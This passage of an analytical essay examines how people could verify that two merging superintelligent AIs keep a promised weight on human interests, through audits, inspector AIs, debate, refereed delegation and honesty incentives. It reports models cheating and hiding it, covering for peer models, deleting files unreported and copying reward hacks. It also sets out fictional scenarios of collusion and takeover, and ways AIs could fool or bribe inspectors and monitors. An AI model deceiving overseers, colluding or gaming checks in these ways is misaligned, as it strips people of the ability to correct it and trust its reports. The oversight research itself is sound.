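Auditors could also suppress the activations that track whether the system is being watched, then repeat the village test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered activations related to test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. If the value the merged system placed on the village's water fell from 50 computers to zero, auditors would know that the earlier result had depended on observation. If it stayed at 50, that would be some of the best evidence a behavioural test could provide, but only if the auditors had found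 every part of the network that tracks whether people are watching. Even the much simpler edit that replaced the rabbit with a mouse worked only about half the time.

Some merged systems could pass all these tests without deception and still neglect human interests later. If the weight given to each party's interests shifts towards whichever party forecasts best, the human share could shrink to almost nothing after the handover. To check for this, auditors would have to feed the system a simulated year of observations and test it again, and the simulation would have to be realistic enough to shift the weights as a real year would.

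### Better tools, and systems built to be read

Interpretability tools are improving quickly. Anthropic says it can now understand its models' inner workings in plain language, which makes dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors commonly use written descriptions of activations before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a security weakness and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

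Their experiments also show that these descriptions can reveal things a model can't report when asked. A small model was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. The descriptions became more informative and accurate when they drew on more layers and more of the preceding text, and when training ended with a brief stage that rewarded true claims. These improvements came within months of the method's publication, and AI systems that do research could speed up further progress.

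Auditors might also get better answers by training the system to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of cases they hadn't trained on. Auditors could train a merged system to predict how many computers it would give up for a village's water, then check a random sample of its predictions by experiment. These checks would catch honest mistakes and clumsy lies, but a system that suspected an audit could make its predictions and behaviour match.

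Building the merged system to be readable might bring the greatest improvement. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports tests of this approach on language models with interpretable layers. The researchers edited a few features and checked whether the model changed its answer, for example from one gendered pronoun to another. Weighing human welfare against hardware is far more complicated, but the merging AIs may want a readable design for their own benefit.

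If the human term were in a known place, auditors could raise its weight from 0.01 to 1 in a copy of the merged system. The human term would then outweigh the hardware term whenever people's stake was more than 0.6 times the hardware AI's, instead of 60 times. This should change the copy's behaviour in a large share of ordinary choices, so the auditors wouldn't need near-ties. If hardly anything changed, they would know that the term wasn't connected to the system's decisions. The copy might notice the alteration and imitate a heavily weighted human term, but it would have to do so across thousands of varied choices. That is harder than giving up a few computers now and then, though perhaps not for a superintelligence.

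People probably couldn't do this work themselves. AI agents investigated the models in AuditBench and made the predictions in Karvonen's experiments, and a merged system would be far larger than any model in either study. People would then have to decide which AI to trust with the audit.

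## A third AI as inspector

People could ask an AI that has no part in the merger to examine the merged system's code and answer a short question, such as whether the system gives human interests the promised weight. They wouldn't have to follow the examination, but they would need good reason to believe the inspector's answer.

### What an inspector needs

A trustworthy inspector would need:

- the ability to understand the merged system well enough to notice a missing, shrunken or cancelled human term
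- access to the whole system, including parts the two AIs would like to keep private
- no stake in the answer
- honesty towards people
- independence from the two AIs, so that neither of them has built, trained or altered it

It may be hard to find an AI that can inspect the merger but has no stake in it, especially if only two blocs remain, a case Dai raised in 2008. An AI able to understand what these blocs are building would probably be powerful enough to join the bargain itself, or would already have merged into one of them.

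People might get round this by separating understanding from power. They could keep a very capable AI on a computer with no network connection, give it no money or machines to control, and use it only to answer questions. They would have to build it before the last two powers began to merge, and keep those powers away from it until the merger began.

Even an inspector with no resources can have something to gain by lying. Suppose the two AIs have promised to give human interests a weight of 0.05 in the merged system. They could drop the human term, give a weight of 0.01 to whatever the inspector values, and keep the other 0.04 for themselves. The inspector would find the extra term while reading the merged system, so isolating it from the two AIs doesn't prevent bribery. A reliable inspector would have to want nothing that the merged system could provide, or be honest even when it would benefit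 from lying.

Current models sometimes give false reports without any bribe. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight leading models tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes scenarios in which a model had to grade another model's work, and a low grade would get the other model shut down. Some graders raised the scores, and some graded accurately when they thought people were watching but cheated when they thought nobody was. An inspector that expected people to delete a merged system after a bad report might be lenient in the same way.

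Nobody knows why the models did this. Google DeepMind had traced earlier cases of models protecting themselves largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. But Dawn Song, who led the newer research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not do this. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, openly refused to do tasks that would get another model shut down. A refusal from an inspector would be much better than a false pass, because people would know they had no answer.

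### Who checked the inspector?

A superintelligent inspector is as hard for people to check as the merged system. They could ask another AI to inspect the inspector, but then they would have to check that AI too.

Adding a second inspector may not help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges never have information that earlier ones lacked. To add information, a second inspector would therefore have to examine the merged system or the first inspector's internals, not just the first inspector's report.

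The best reply is that people can build trust in steps. They start with an AI weak enough for them to check thoroughly. That AI helps them check a slightly stronger one, which helps them check the next, until they have an inspector that can understand the merged system. No checker has to judge something far beyond its own ability.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain of overseers would work. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They gave each model a chess-style rating in each role and worked out how these ratings rise with general ability. From this they calculated the chance that every step in the chain would succeed, using the number of steps that gave the best odds.

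The table shows their estimates when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. These ratings come from people comparing models' answers, and a 400-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% |
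| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, and a superintelligence would presumably be far more than 400 points ahead of any AI that people could check unaided.

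Small risks also add up along a chain. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. In the calculations, extra steps helped when overseers tended to beat opponents of equal ability. When opponents tended to win such matches, a single large step usually gave the best odds, though they were still poor.

These estimates are rough. The games were simple, the researchers told the models to misbehave, and real steps might not be independent of each other. Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to inspecting a merger, and its figure may be too low. Smarter models did better at hiding backdoors mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect than those by other models. The calculation assumes that the smarter models' advantage keeps growing, but it should level off once nearly every backdoor works. On the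 other hand, many of these backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and two superintelligences would hide theirs much better.

Later experiments suggest that an inspector's task can matter as much as its ability. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well AI judges spot deception by AI agents. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger. The paper proposes a method in which the judge only picks out simple facts, and a conventional logic program works out what follows from them. This method stayed above 90% accuracy even when a judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) assessed an agent with 72 billion.

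*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. Even with all the information they needed, the models scored on average about 39 percentage points below the best possible result. More capable models weren't noticeably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest link. A 20-line program got the best possible score, and models reached 99.7% and 100% once the researchers told them what to compare.

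People should ask an inspector precise questions. An inspector asked whether the merged system "treats people well" might overlook a term for human utility that another term cancels. It would be more likely to find the problem if people told it to add up every coefficient on human utility and compare the total with the promised weight. Precise questions also make trust in steps more plausible, because a weaker AI can check a sum that it couldn't have found by itself.

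### Inspectors that keep secrets

The two AIs may not want to give an inspector full access. To rule out cancellation, the inspector would have to read each AI's own utility function, which could reveal how that AI would bargain or fight if the merger fell through.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest letting an AI model see secret information but reveal only a verdict. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business handles private data safely, and the business doesn't want to expose its other secrets. The two agree on a model and a question. The model then reads the business's code and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

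In a merger, people and the two AIs would have to verify several things before they could rely on such an inspector:

1. The model is the one they agreed on, and it is competent and impartial.
2. Its instructions contain the agreed question and nothing else.
3. It receives only the agreed material, and only the permitted answers can come out.
4. It keeps no memory of what it has read.
5. The hardware enforces all of this.

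Shumailov and colleagues imagine going as far as building the model into a chip, using X-rays to compare the chip with its blueprints, and running it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. As with a proof, people would also have to make sure that the AIs install the code the inspector read.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the AIs would probably insist on allowing only a few questions.

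A zero-knowledge proof would keep the same information secret and give a much stronger guarantee, but it can only verify an exact claim. An AI inspector can assess vaguer questions, such as whether the merged system's definition of "human" covers everyone it should. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on the model's competence and the environment it runs in, not on mathematics.

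Duddu and He built the first working version of this idea in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for tasks such as answering questions about a confidential document. The model runs in a protected part of a computer that other software can't read. To prove which program is running, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code, combines it with a random number that the other party has just chosen, and signs the result with a secret key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

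Everyone who uses this system has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Duddu and He also leave aside attacks that infer secrets indirectly, such as from how long a computation takes. These gaps are serious when two of the parties are superintelligences, because they might be able to break into any chip that people make, and if they made the chip instead, people couldn't check it. The signature also shows only which program ran, not whether its verdict was right.

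Letting the AIs examine the inspector creates another problem. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers who have a copy of a model can search in private for inputs that fool it. Suppose an inspector wrongly approves only one in 100,000 dishonest designs. If the AIs can try a million dishonest designs on their own copy of the inspector, they should expect to find about ten that pass.

### When two AIs inspect each other

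If people have no outside inspector, they might ask two rival AIs to inspect each other. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional account of how this could go. It isn't evidence about what real systems would do, but it illustrates how people could fail to benefit from an inspection even if its findings are correct.

In the story, the US government orders two AIs to evaluate each other. Elara-3 is honest, while Agent-4 secretly works against its makers. Officials isolate the test copies from the AIs' other copies to prevent collusion. Within a week, the two AIs devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to come up with.

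Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 is more intelligent, has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and draws attention to everything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts down Agent-4 anyway, because it seems more likely than not to be misaligned. Chinese researchers ask their own AI, Deep-1, to help interpret the findings. Deep-1 is secretly Agent-4's ally and persuades most of them to doubt the results.

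The two AIs in the story accuse each other. They would do this whichever one was honest, so people can't work out which to trust from the accusations alone. For that, people need evidence they can check for themselves.

Experiments on debate suggest when a weak judge can manage this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had AI judges assess a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems, sometimes with another AI as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In the other two, judges did much less checking once a critic was involved. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

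People may be better at this than weak AI judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate led human judges to correct their mistakes, while the results for AI judges were mixed. But some of the AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, and the tasks were much simpler than inspecting a merger, so these results may not carry over to superintelligent debaters.

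Mutual inspection would work even less well for two merging AIs than for Elara-3 and Agent-4. Elara-3 wanted to expose its rival, but two merging AIs would both gain from leaving out the term for human interests. Later in the story, even Elara-3 makes a deal with Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor, and the three design a new AI to enforce it. Most governments think this AI only enforces an arms treaty, but it also divides up space among the three AIs. People would do better to ask for mutual inspection while the AIs are still rivals.

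### Several inspectors

Using several inspectors makes people less dependent on any one of them. If three inspectors each miss cheating 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

If there is also a 10% chance that all three miss the cheating because of a shared flaw, such as a blind spot for one way of hiding a term, the total chance that they all miss it becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008, or about 10.7%.

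| Chance of a shared flaw | All of 3 inspectors miss the cheating | All of 10 inspectors miss the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, adding seven more inspectors hardly helps. Cutting that chance to 1% helps far more. Extra inspectors also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly fails an honest merger 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three will do so 14% of the time, and at least one of ten will do so 40%.

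Current models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent mistakes would have been right 99.99% of the time.

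A standard formula shows how much independent information a panel provides:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

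*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

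When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right less often (91.5%) than the three models from different companies (93.3%). Weaker inspectors add variety, but they are no use if they can't understand the merged system.

All these mistakes were accidental, whereas two merging AIs would search for a flaw that their inspectors shared. The inspectors might also collude with them. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can make collusion very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. People could use many inspectors with different designs and training, keep them apart, and ask each a single question. They could also design the inspection so that one honest inspector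 is enough to expose the cheating.

One objection is that superintelligences that would all gain by cooperating would find a way to do so, even without communicating. The merging AIs could bribe the inspectors by writing something they value into the merged system's objective, which every inspector would read. But the merging AIs would have to include something for each inspector without knowing what all of them value, and a single honest report could ruin the plan. That report would have to point to evidence that people could check, because otherwise they couldn't tell it from a false alarm.

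People could make cheating harder still by choosing the inspectors at random after the AIs have committed to a design. Suppose people have 20 inspectors, and the AIs have found a dishonest design that fools 12 of them. If the AIs know in advance which three will inspect it, they can choose a design that fools those three. If people draw three at random afterwards, the chance that the design fools all three is (12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18), or about 19%. The AIs would object to showing their secrets to an inspector they hadn't examined, but they might accept it if they could verify that only a "YES" or "NO" would ever leave the machine.

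## Relying on the honesty of one party

The AIs that build a merged system know more about it than any inspector could learn afterwards. The hardware AI and the telescope AI choose the design, bargain over the weights and check each other's work. If one of them is honest with people, people can ask it whether the merged system contains the human term, but it is difficult to know whether it is honest.

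### Two stories about the same successor

The forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and in both an American AI and a Chinese AI design a joint successor called Consensus-1. These endings are scenarios, not evidence about real systems, and *AI 2027* itself compares guessing such AIs' plans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But they are detailed enough for us to ask what each group of people could have checked.

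In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both AIs secretly work against their makers. They announce that Consensus-1 will want America, China and everyone else to flourish, and international monitors watch America switch over to it. The deal is a real compromise, but only between the two AIs' own goals. Poverty ends, most diseases become curable, and people grow more trusting with every week that passes without trouble. Then, in mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

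The monitors could confirm that the new system had replaced the old one, but they couldn't determine its goals. America's older AIs couldn't help, because two were obsolete and a third, Agent-4, was colluding with its successor, Agent-5. People had a better chance two years earlier, when researchers found signs that Agent-4 might be working against them. A committee voted 6–4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 then designed Agent-5.

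In the slowdown ending, America shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with AIs whose written reasoning people can follow. This leads to Safer-4, which is honest with the American government. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, contacts Safer-4 in secret, admits that it doesn't care about China, and offers a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space and design Consensus-1 to enforce the division. They also write a decoy peace treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the treaty. China's leaders discover the betrayal in 2030, when their AI systems sabotage their attempts to suppress protests, and a coup removes them.

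A month before the deal, American diplomats warned Chinese leaders that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned and offered to prove it if they could examine its weights, the numbers that make up its network. The Chinese leaders suspected a trick. The Americans then offered tests that China could run by itself. Older Chinese models built and ran the tests, and DeepCent-2 passed. But DeepCent-2 may already have been running security in the data centres where the tests took place. To get a reliable result, Chinese officials would have needed computers that DeepCent-2 had never controlled, set aside before it became powerful.

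Kokotajlo and his co-writers also consider whether American officials could have proved their sincerity with a lie detector. China wouldn't trust a detector that American AIs had built, and Chinese AIs could rig their own to make truthful Americans look like liars.

The White House couldn't check Safer-4's report either. DeepCent-2 made its admission deniably, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. A dishonest Safer-4 could have given an equally convincing false account of the conversation. Americans had better grounds for trust than the Chinese only because researchers had read the reasoning of Safer-4's early predecessors, and had then relied on each generation to help build the next. If the researchers made a mistake at any step, they would find out too late.

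Safer-4 also told the truth to a narrow audience, the White House, while the public heard about the decoy treaty. In the 2026 story by AI Futures Project, the honest Elara-3 tells the White House that the three AIs will split space 50/25/25, with one of the 25% shares for America and its allies, but only the highest levels of the government learn of this. An honest party to a real merger might likewise care about, and report to, only the people it answers to, so everyone else would need to know whom it counts as "human".

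In that story, the AIs finish Consensus-1 and are still not entirely sure that it will honour their agreement. So even an honest AI can be wrong about what it has built, and people should ask how confident it is as well as what it believes.

### Why rivalry doesn't protect people

Two rival AI systems will probably each expose any lie by the other that harms them. But both benefit from leaving out the term for human interests, so neither has that reason to expose a lie about it.

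Suppose each party's share of resources equals its weight, with 0.60 for hardware, 0.39 for telescopes and 0.01 for people. If the AIs drop the human term and rescale the other two weights to sum to 1, each AI's share grows by about 1%, to about 0.606 for the hardware AI and 0.394 for the telescope AI. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 is similarly willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of resources.

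A gain of 1% may not be worth the risk of getting caught. Suppose people could wreck the merger if they discovered the omission before the handover, and each AI would lose a fifth of its share in the conflict that followed. An AI that wants the largest share on average should then cheat only if the chance of exposure is below a threshold, which depends on how much the AIs promised people.

| Share promised to people | Each AI's gain from cheating | Cheating pays if the chance of exposure is below |
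|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | about 21% |
| 1% | 1.0% | about 5% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | about 1 in 200,000 |

The AIs therefore have little reason to cheat people who ask for little. This is another argument for promising people something modest and capped rather than giving weight to ever-growing human happiness.

It is also risky to suggest cheating, because if the hardware AI proposes dropping the human term, its rival can report the proposal. That may be why DeepCent-2 makes its offer in a form it can deny.

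This reply depends on people being able to do real damage when they find out. If they can't, the AIs lose nothing by being exposed, and even a gain of a millionth is worth taking. The AIs might also be able to estimate the chance of exposure very well, since they would know which audits people could run. And the threat ends at the handover, so the AIs would go unpunished for any omission that people hadn't discovered by then.

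More than two AIs might take part, which would improve the odds that at least one is honest with people. Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 Response* that the forecast overlooks other large American companies, such as Anthropic and Meta, that would probably still matter. If each AI independently had a 30% chance of being honest, the chance of at least one honest AI would be 51% with two AIs and 83% with five. People would still have to work out which one to believe.

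### Finding a lie when one of two AIs is honest

Computer scientists have found ways for a weak judge to reach the truth without knowing which witness is honest, as long as one of them is. In the early 2010s, building on work from the 1980s and 1990s, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation of computation, in which a weak computer gives the same long calculation to two powerful ones. If their answers differ, the weak computer finds the first step on which they disagree and does that step itself to see which one is right.

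Suppose people want to know the total coefficient on human utility in the merged system's objective. The total is the sum of eight entries spread through the objective, and it should be 0.01. One AI honestly reports a total of −0.02. The other ignores an entry of −0.03 that comes from the hardware AI's dislike of people, and claims the total is 0.01. The judge asks both for their running totals at a few points.

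| Entries added so far | Honest AI's total | Dishonest AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The AIs agree on the total after five entries but disagree after six, so they must disagree about the sixth entry. The judge looks up that entry, sees −0.03, and knows who lied. If the dishonest AI had lied about a different entry, its totals would still have differed from the true ones at some point, and the judge could have found that point with the same search.

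Each question halves the part of the list that could contain the lie, so a list of a million entries takes about 20 questions and a list of a trillion about 40. The judge only has to read one entry and add two numbers, without understanding the whole objective. For more complicated calculations, where the computer's full memory at each step is too large to send, the AIs can send short cryptographic fingerprints of it.

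*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the idea to judging opaque AI models. A judge wants to pick the more accurate of two models but can check very few of their answers, perhaps because each check requires an expensive experiment. In the simplest method, the judge chooses some test cases and asks two competing AIs to report each model's answers and the correct answers. If the reports conflict, the judge checks one disputed value, then accepts the rest of the report from whichever AI was right about it.

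The more elaborate methods require very little investigation by the judge. Suppose two designs for a merged system each face a million situations, all equally important, and each decision either harms people or doesn't. If the better design harms people in 100 situations, a judge could nearly always pick a design that harms people in at most 110, while investigating only one situation itself. If the judge had only one AI to question, it would have to investigate almost all the situations.

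Two obstacles make this hard to use on a real merger. First, the AIs may have to do an enormous amount of work, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the amount of detail in each situation, though prior knowledge of the designs can reduce it. Second, the judge needs a way to establish the truth about the situation it investigates. Unlike with a protein, people can't run an experiment to learn how their descendants will fare long after the handover.

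Debate applies the same idea to ordinary arguments. Two AIs argue about a question and keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to assess. This suits questions that no calculation can settle, such as whether the merged system's definition of "human" leaves anyone out. But a dishonest AI can make the flaw in its case very hard to find by supporting a false conclusion with a thousand plausible claims, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent might be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to tell the judge which claim to check. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The 2026 experiments with weak AI judges gave mixed results even on coding and logic problems, which have definite right answers.

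All these methods assume that one side wants the truth known. Canetti and colleagues say that a contest only one side can win can replace this assumption, and that such methods often seem to keep working when both sides are self-interested but have opposite goals. The hardware AI and the telescope AI have opposite goals when they argue over the ratio of their own weights, but the same goal when a judge asks about the human term. Both would report 0.01, and the judge would find no dispute and accept the lie without checking any entries.

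Two dishonest AIs could do even better by pretending to disagree about some harmless detail and letting the telescope AI lose. A judge who assumes that one of them is honest would conclude that it must be the hardware AI, and would believe whatever the hardware AI reports next. People could protect themselves by never treating one AI's lie as proof that the other is honest, but they would lose much of the efficiency because they'd have to keep checking the winner.

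### How much a "yes" is worth

Without a way to check, people have to rely on how much they already trust the AI they ask. Suppose an honest AI gets a term for human interests into the merged system 90% of the time, while a dishonest AI includes it only 10% of the time, perhaps when the other party insists. The honest AI always reports truthfully, and the dishonest one always says the term is there.

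If the AI has a 70% chance of being honest, then about 700 of 1,000 such mergers would involve an honest AI. The honest AIs secure the term in 630 cases and say "yes", and they admit failure in the other 70. The 300 dishonest AIs secure it in 30 cases but say "yes" in all 300. People hear "yes" 930 times, and it is true 660 times, or 71% of the time. Since the term is present in 660 of the 1,000 mergers, they should have been 66% confident before asking, so hearing "yes" should raise their confidence by only about 5 percentage points.

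| Chance that the AI is honest | Confidence before asking | Confidence after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 66% | 71% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 89% | 99% |

If people ask the AI whether the merger gives weight to human interests and it says yes, their confidence that it does ends up close to the chance that the AI is honest. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from what they knew about the AI beforehand.

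A "no" is far more informative. In this example only honest AIs ever say "no", so people who hear it can be sure that the term is missing. A real AI might have other motives for saying "no", such as wrecking a merger it regrets, but people should still take it very seriously.

A mediocre check would help more than the AI's word does. If an audit catches half of the false "yes" answers in the 70% case, 135 of the 270 lies remain, and a "yes" that passes the audit is true 83% of the time. If the audit catches 90% of the lies, that rises to 96%, slightly better than the unaudited word of an AI that is 95% likely to be honest. So making an AI's claims easy to check may be more useful than continuing to raise trust in the AI itself.

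### What cheating rates show about honesty

People might hope to get a figure like 95% from tests of how AIs behave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

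The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to ignore, and a high rate is a good reason to distrust a model. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that cheating when the stakes are low is a warning about situations where they are higher. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic research from August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

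A low rate is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a patient liar would also behave well on storage tasks. In the race ending, for example, Agent-5 mostly behaves well while it gathers power. If such a liar and an honest AI would both score 0.8%, someone who thought an AI was 70% likely to be honest before seeing that score should still think so afterward. The tests are better at detecting AIs that are careless or impulsive.

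Cheating on a task also differs from lying about it, and lying matters more here. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined both in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models it tested had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, though newer models have since come out.

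When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. That would still be a problem in a merger, because an AI could sincerely report that it had kept its promise to people after interpreting the promise in a way no person intended. Some models also considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then did it anyway.

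Most of these tests also study one AI at a time, whereas a merger involves at least two. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously watched a cheat succeed and 32% among agents that had started with no earlier submissions to look at.

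The result makes it unsafe to assume that an AI with a cheating rate of 0.8% on its own would keep that rate while working closely with a partner that cheats. However, copying a teammate's shortcut is very different from conspiring against humanity, and superintelligences might be less easily influenced.

A closer test would pair two models in a miniature merger. Each model would get a share of some reward, and 1% would be due to a third party who couldn't read the agreement. The researchers would record how often the models dropped the third party's share and whether either model reported it. Even then, the models would probably know that nothing important depended on their answers.

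### Paying an AI to tell the truth

If people can't find an honest AI, they could try to reward an AI for being honest. An AI that cares only about telescopes would still reveal that the merger left out human interests if it got more telescopes for doing so.

In the earlier example, the telescope AI gains about 0.004 by keeping quiet. People could offer it part of their own promised 0.01 to speak up, and the more it trusts them to keep their word, the less they have to offer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, they have to offer at least 0.0079, which leaves them 0.0021. If it thinks the chance is 90%, an offer of 0.0044 is enough, and they keep 0.0056.

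The hardware AI can make the telescope AI a competing offer. It could let the telescope AI have the whole 0.01 that the AIs take from people and still be no worse off than under an honest merger. People therefore can't reliably outbid it by offering parts of the same 0.01. They'd do better to offer something the AIs need before the handover, such as electricity, factories or permission to build. They should also reward only evidence they can check, or they would be rewarding AIs for inventing accusations.

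Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses a simpler deal of this kind, in which a company compensates an AI for revealing how far its goals differ from what people want. The compensation could be computing time to use as it likes or money for causes it chooses, with oversight to prevent it from using either for a takeover. But an AI has good reason to doubt such an offer, because people control its memory and everything it sees, and they routinely test it with made-up situations. It might reveal its goals and then learn that the offer was an experiment.

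The essay proposes three remedies. Companies could stop running experiments that involve fake deals, while still using false scenarios for other purposes, such as checking that an AI won't help build weapons. They could choose a string of characters and never lie to an AI when that string is present. They could also promise to compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people, particularly if someone had deceived it about its situation, and keep records so that investigators could later work out what each AI was owed.

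These remedies would conflict with some audits. An auditor who stages a false handover teaches AIs that announcements about mergers may be fake. Redwood Research accepts that honest bargaining rules out some experiments and so involves a similar loss of knowledge about AI behaviour, but it thinks the number of forbidden experiments can stay small. For a merger, people would have to decide in advance whether they expected to learn more from a staged handover or from an AI that believed their offers.

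Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. The company would put its most important statements between "honesty tags", which only a few administrators could use. Software would remove the tags from everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The company would train its AIs on internal records of how it follows the policy, including violations, and would keep the weights of every AI it deploys so that it could compensate them later.

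The draft has gaps that a merging AI would notice. It doesn't explain how the company could change the policy, and it states only an intention on compensation, not a firm commitment. It also covers a single company, but two merging AIs might come from different companies or countries. An AI considering a confession would want to know whether everyone who could punish it had accepted the same terms.

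The merger weakens any promise of a later reward. If the merged system takes control, people may have nothing left to give, so the telescope AI would have to believe that confessing would stop the handover or change the design. Otherwise it would risk angering the hardware AI for a reward that might never arrive. People could reduce the risk of it getting nothing by giving part of the reward up front.

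Forethought recommends adopting such a policy early. Years of public argument about whether a company keeps its word would be hard to fake, and AIs could read that argument in their training data or online. An offer first made during a merger would have no such history.

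## Supervising how the merged system is built and installed

People who can't tell whether an AI is honest could instead watch what it builds. In the 2008 post, Dai expected the merging AIs to watch each other this way, each verifying during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed mix. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

An existing AI controls what outsiders see of it. The hardware AI, for example, could show its rival a harmless program while running a different one on its own machines. If two AIs build a new machine together, they can start with it empty and watch everything that goes in.

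People supervising the work would want to know whether the AIs built the agreed design, whether the inspected system is the one that runs, and whether it stays the same afterwards.

### Building the successor together

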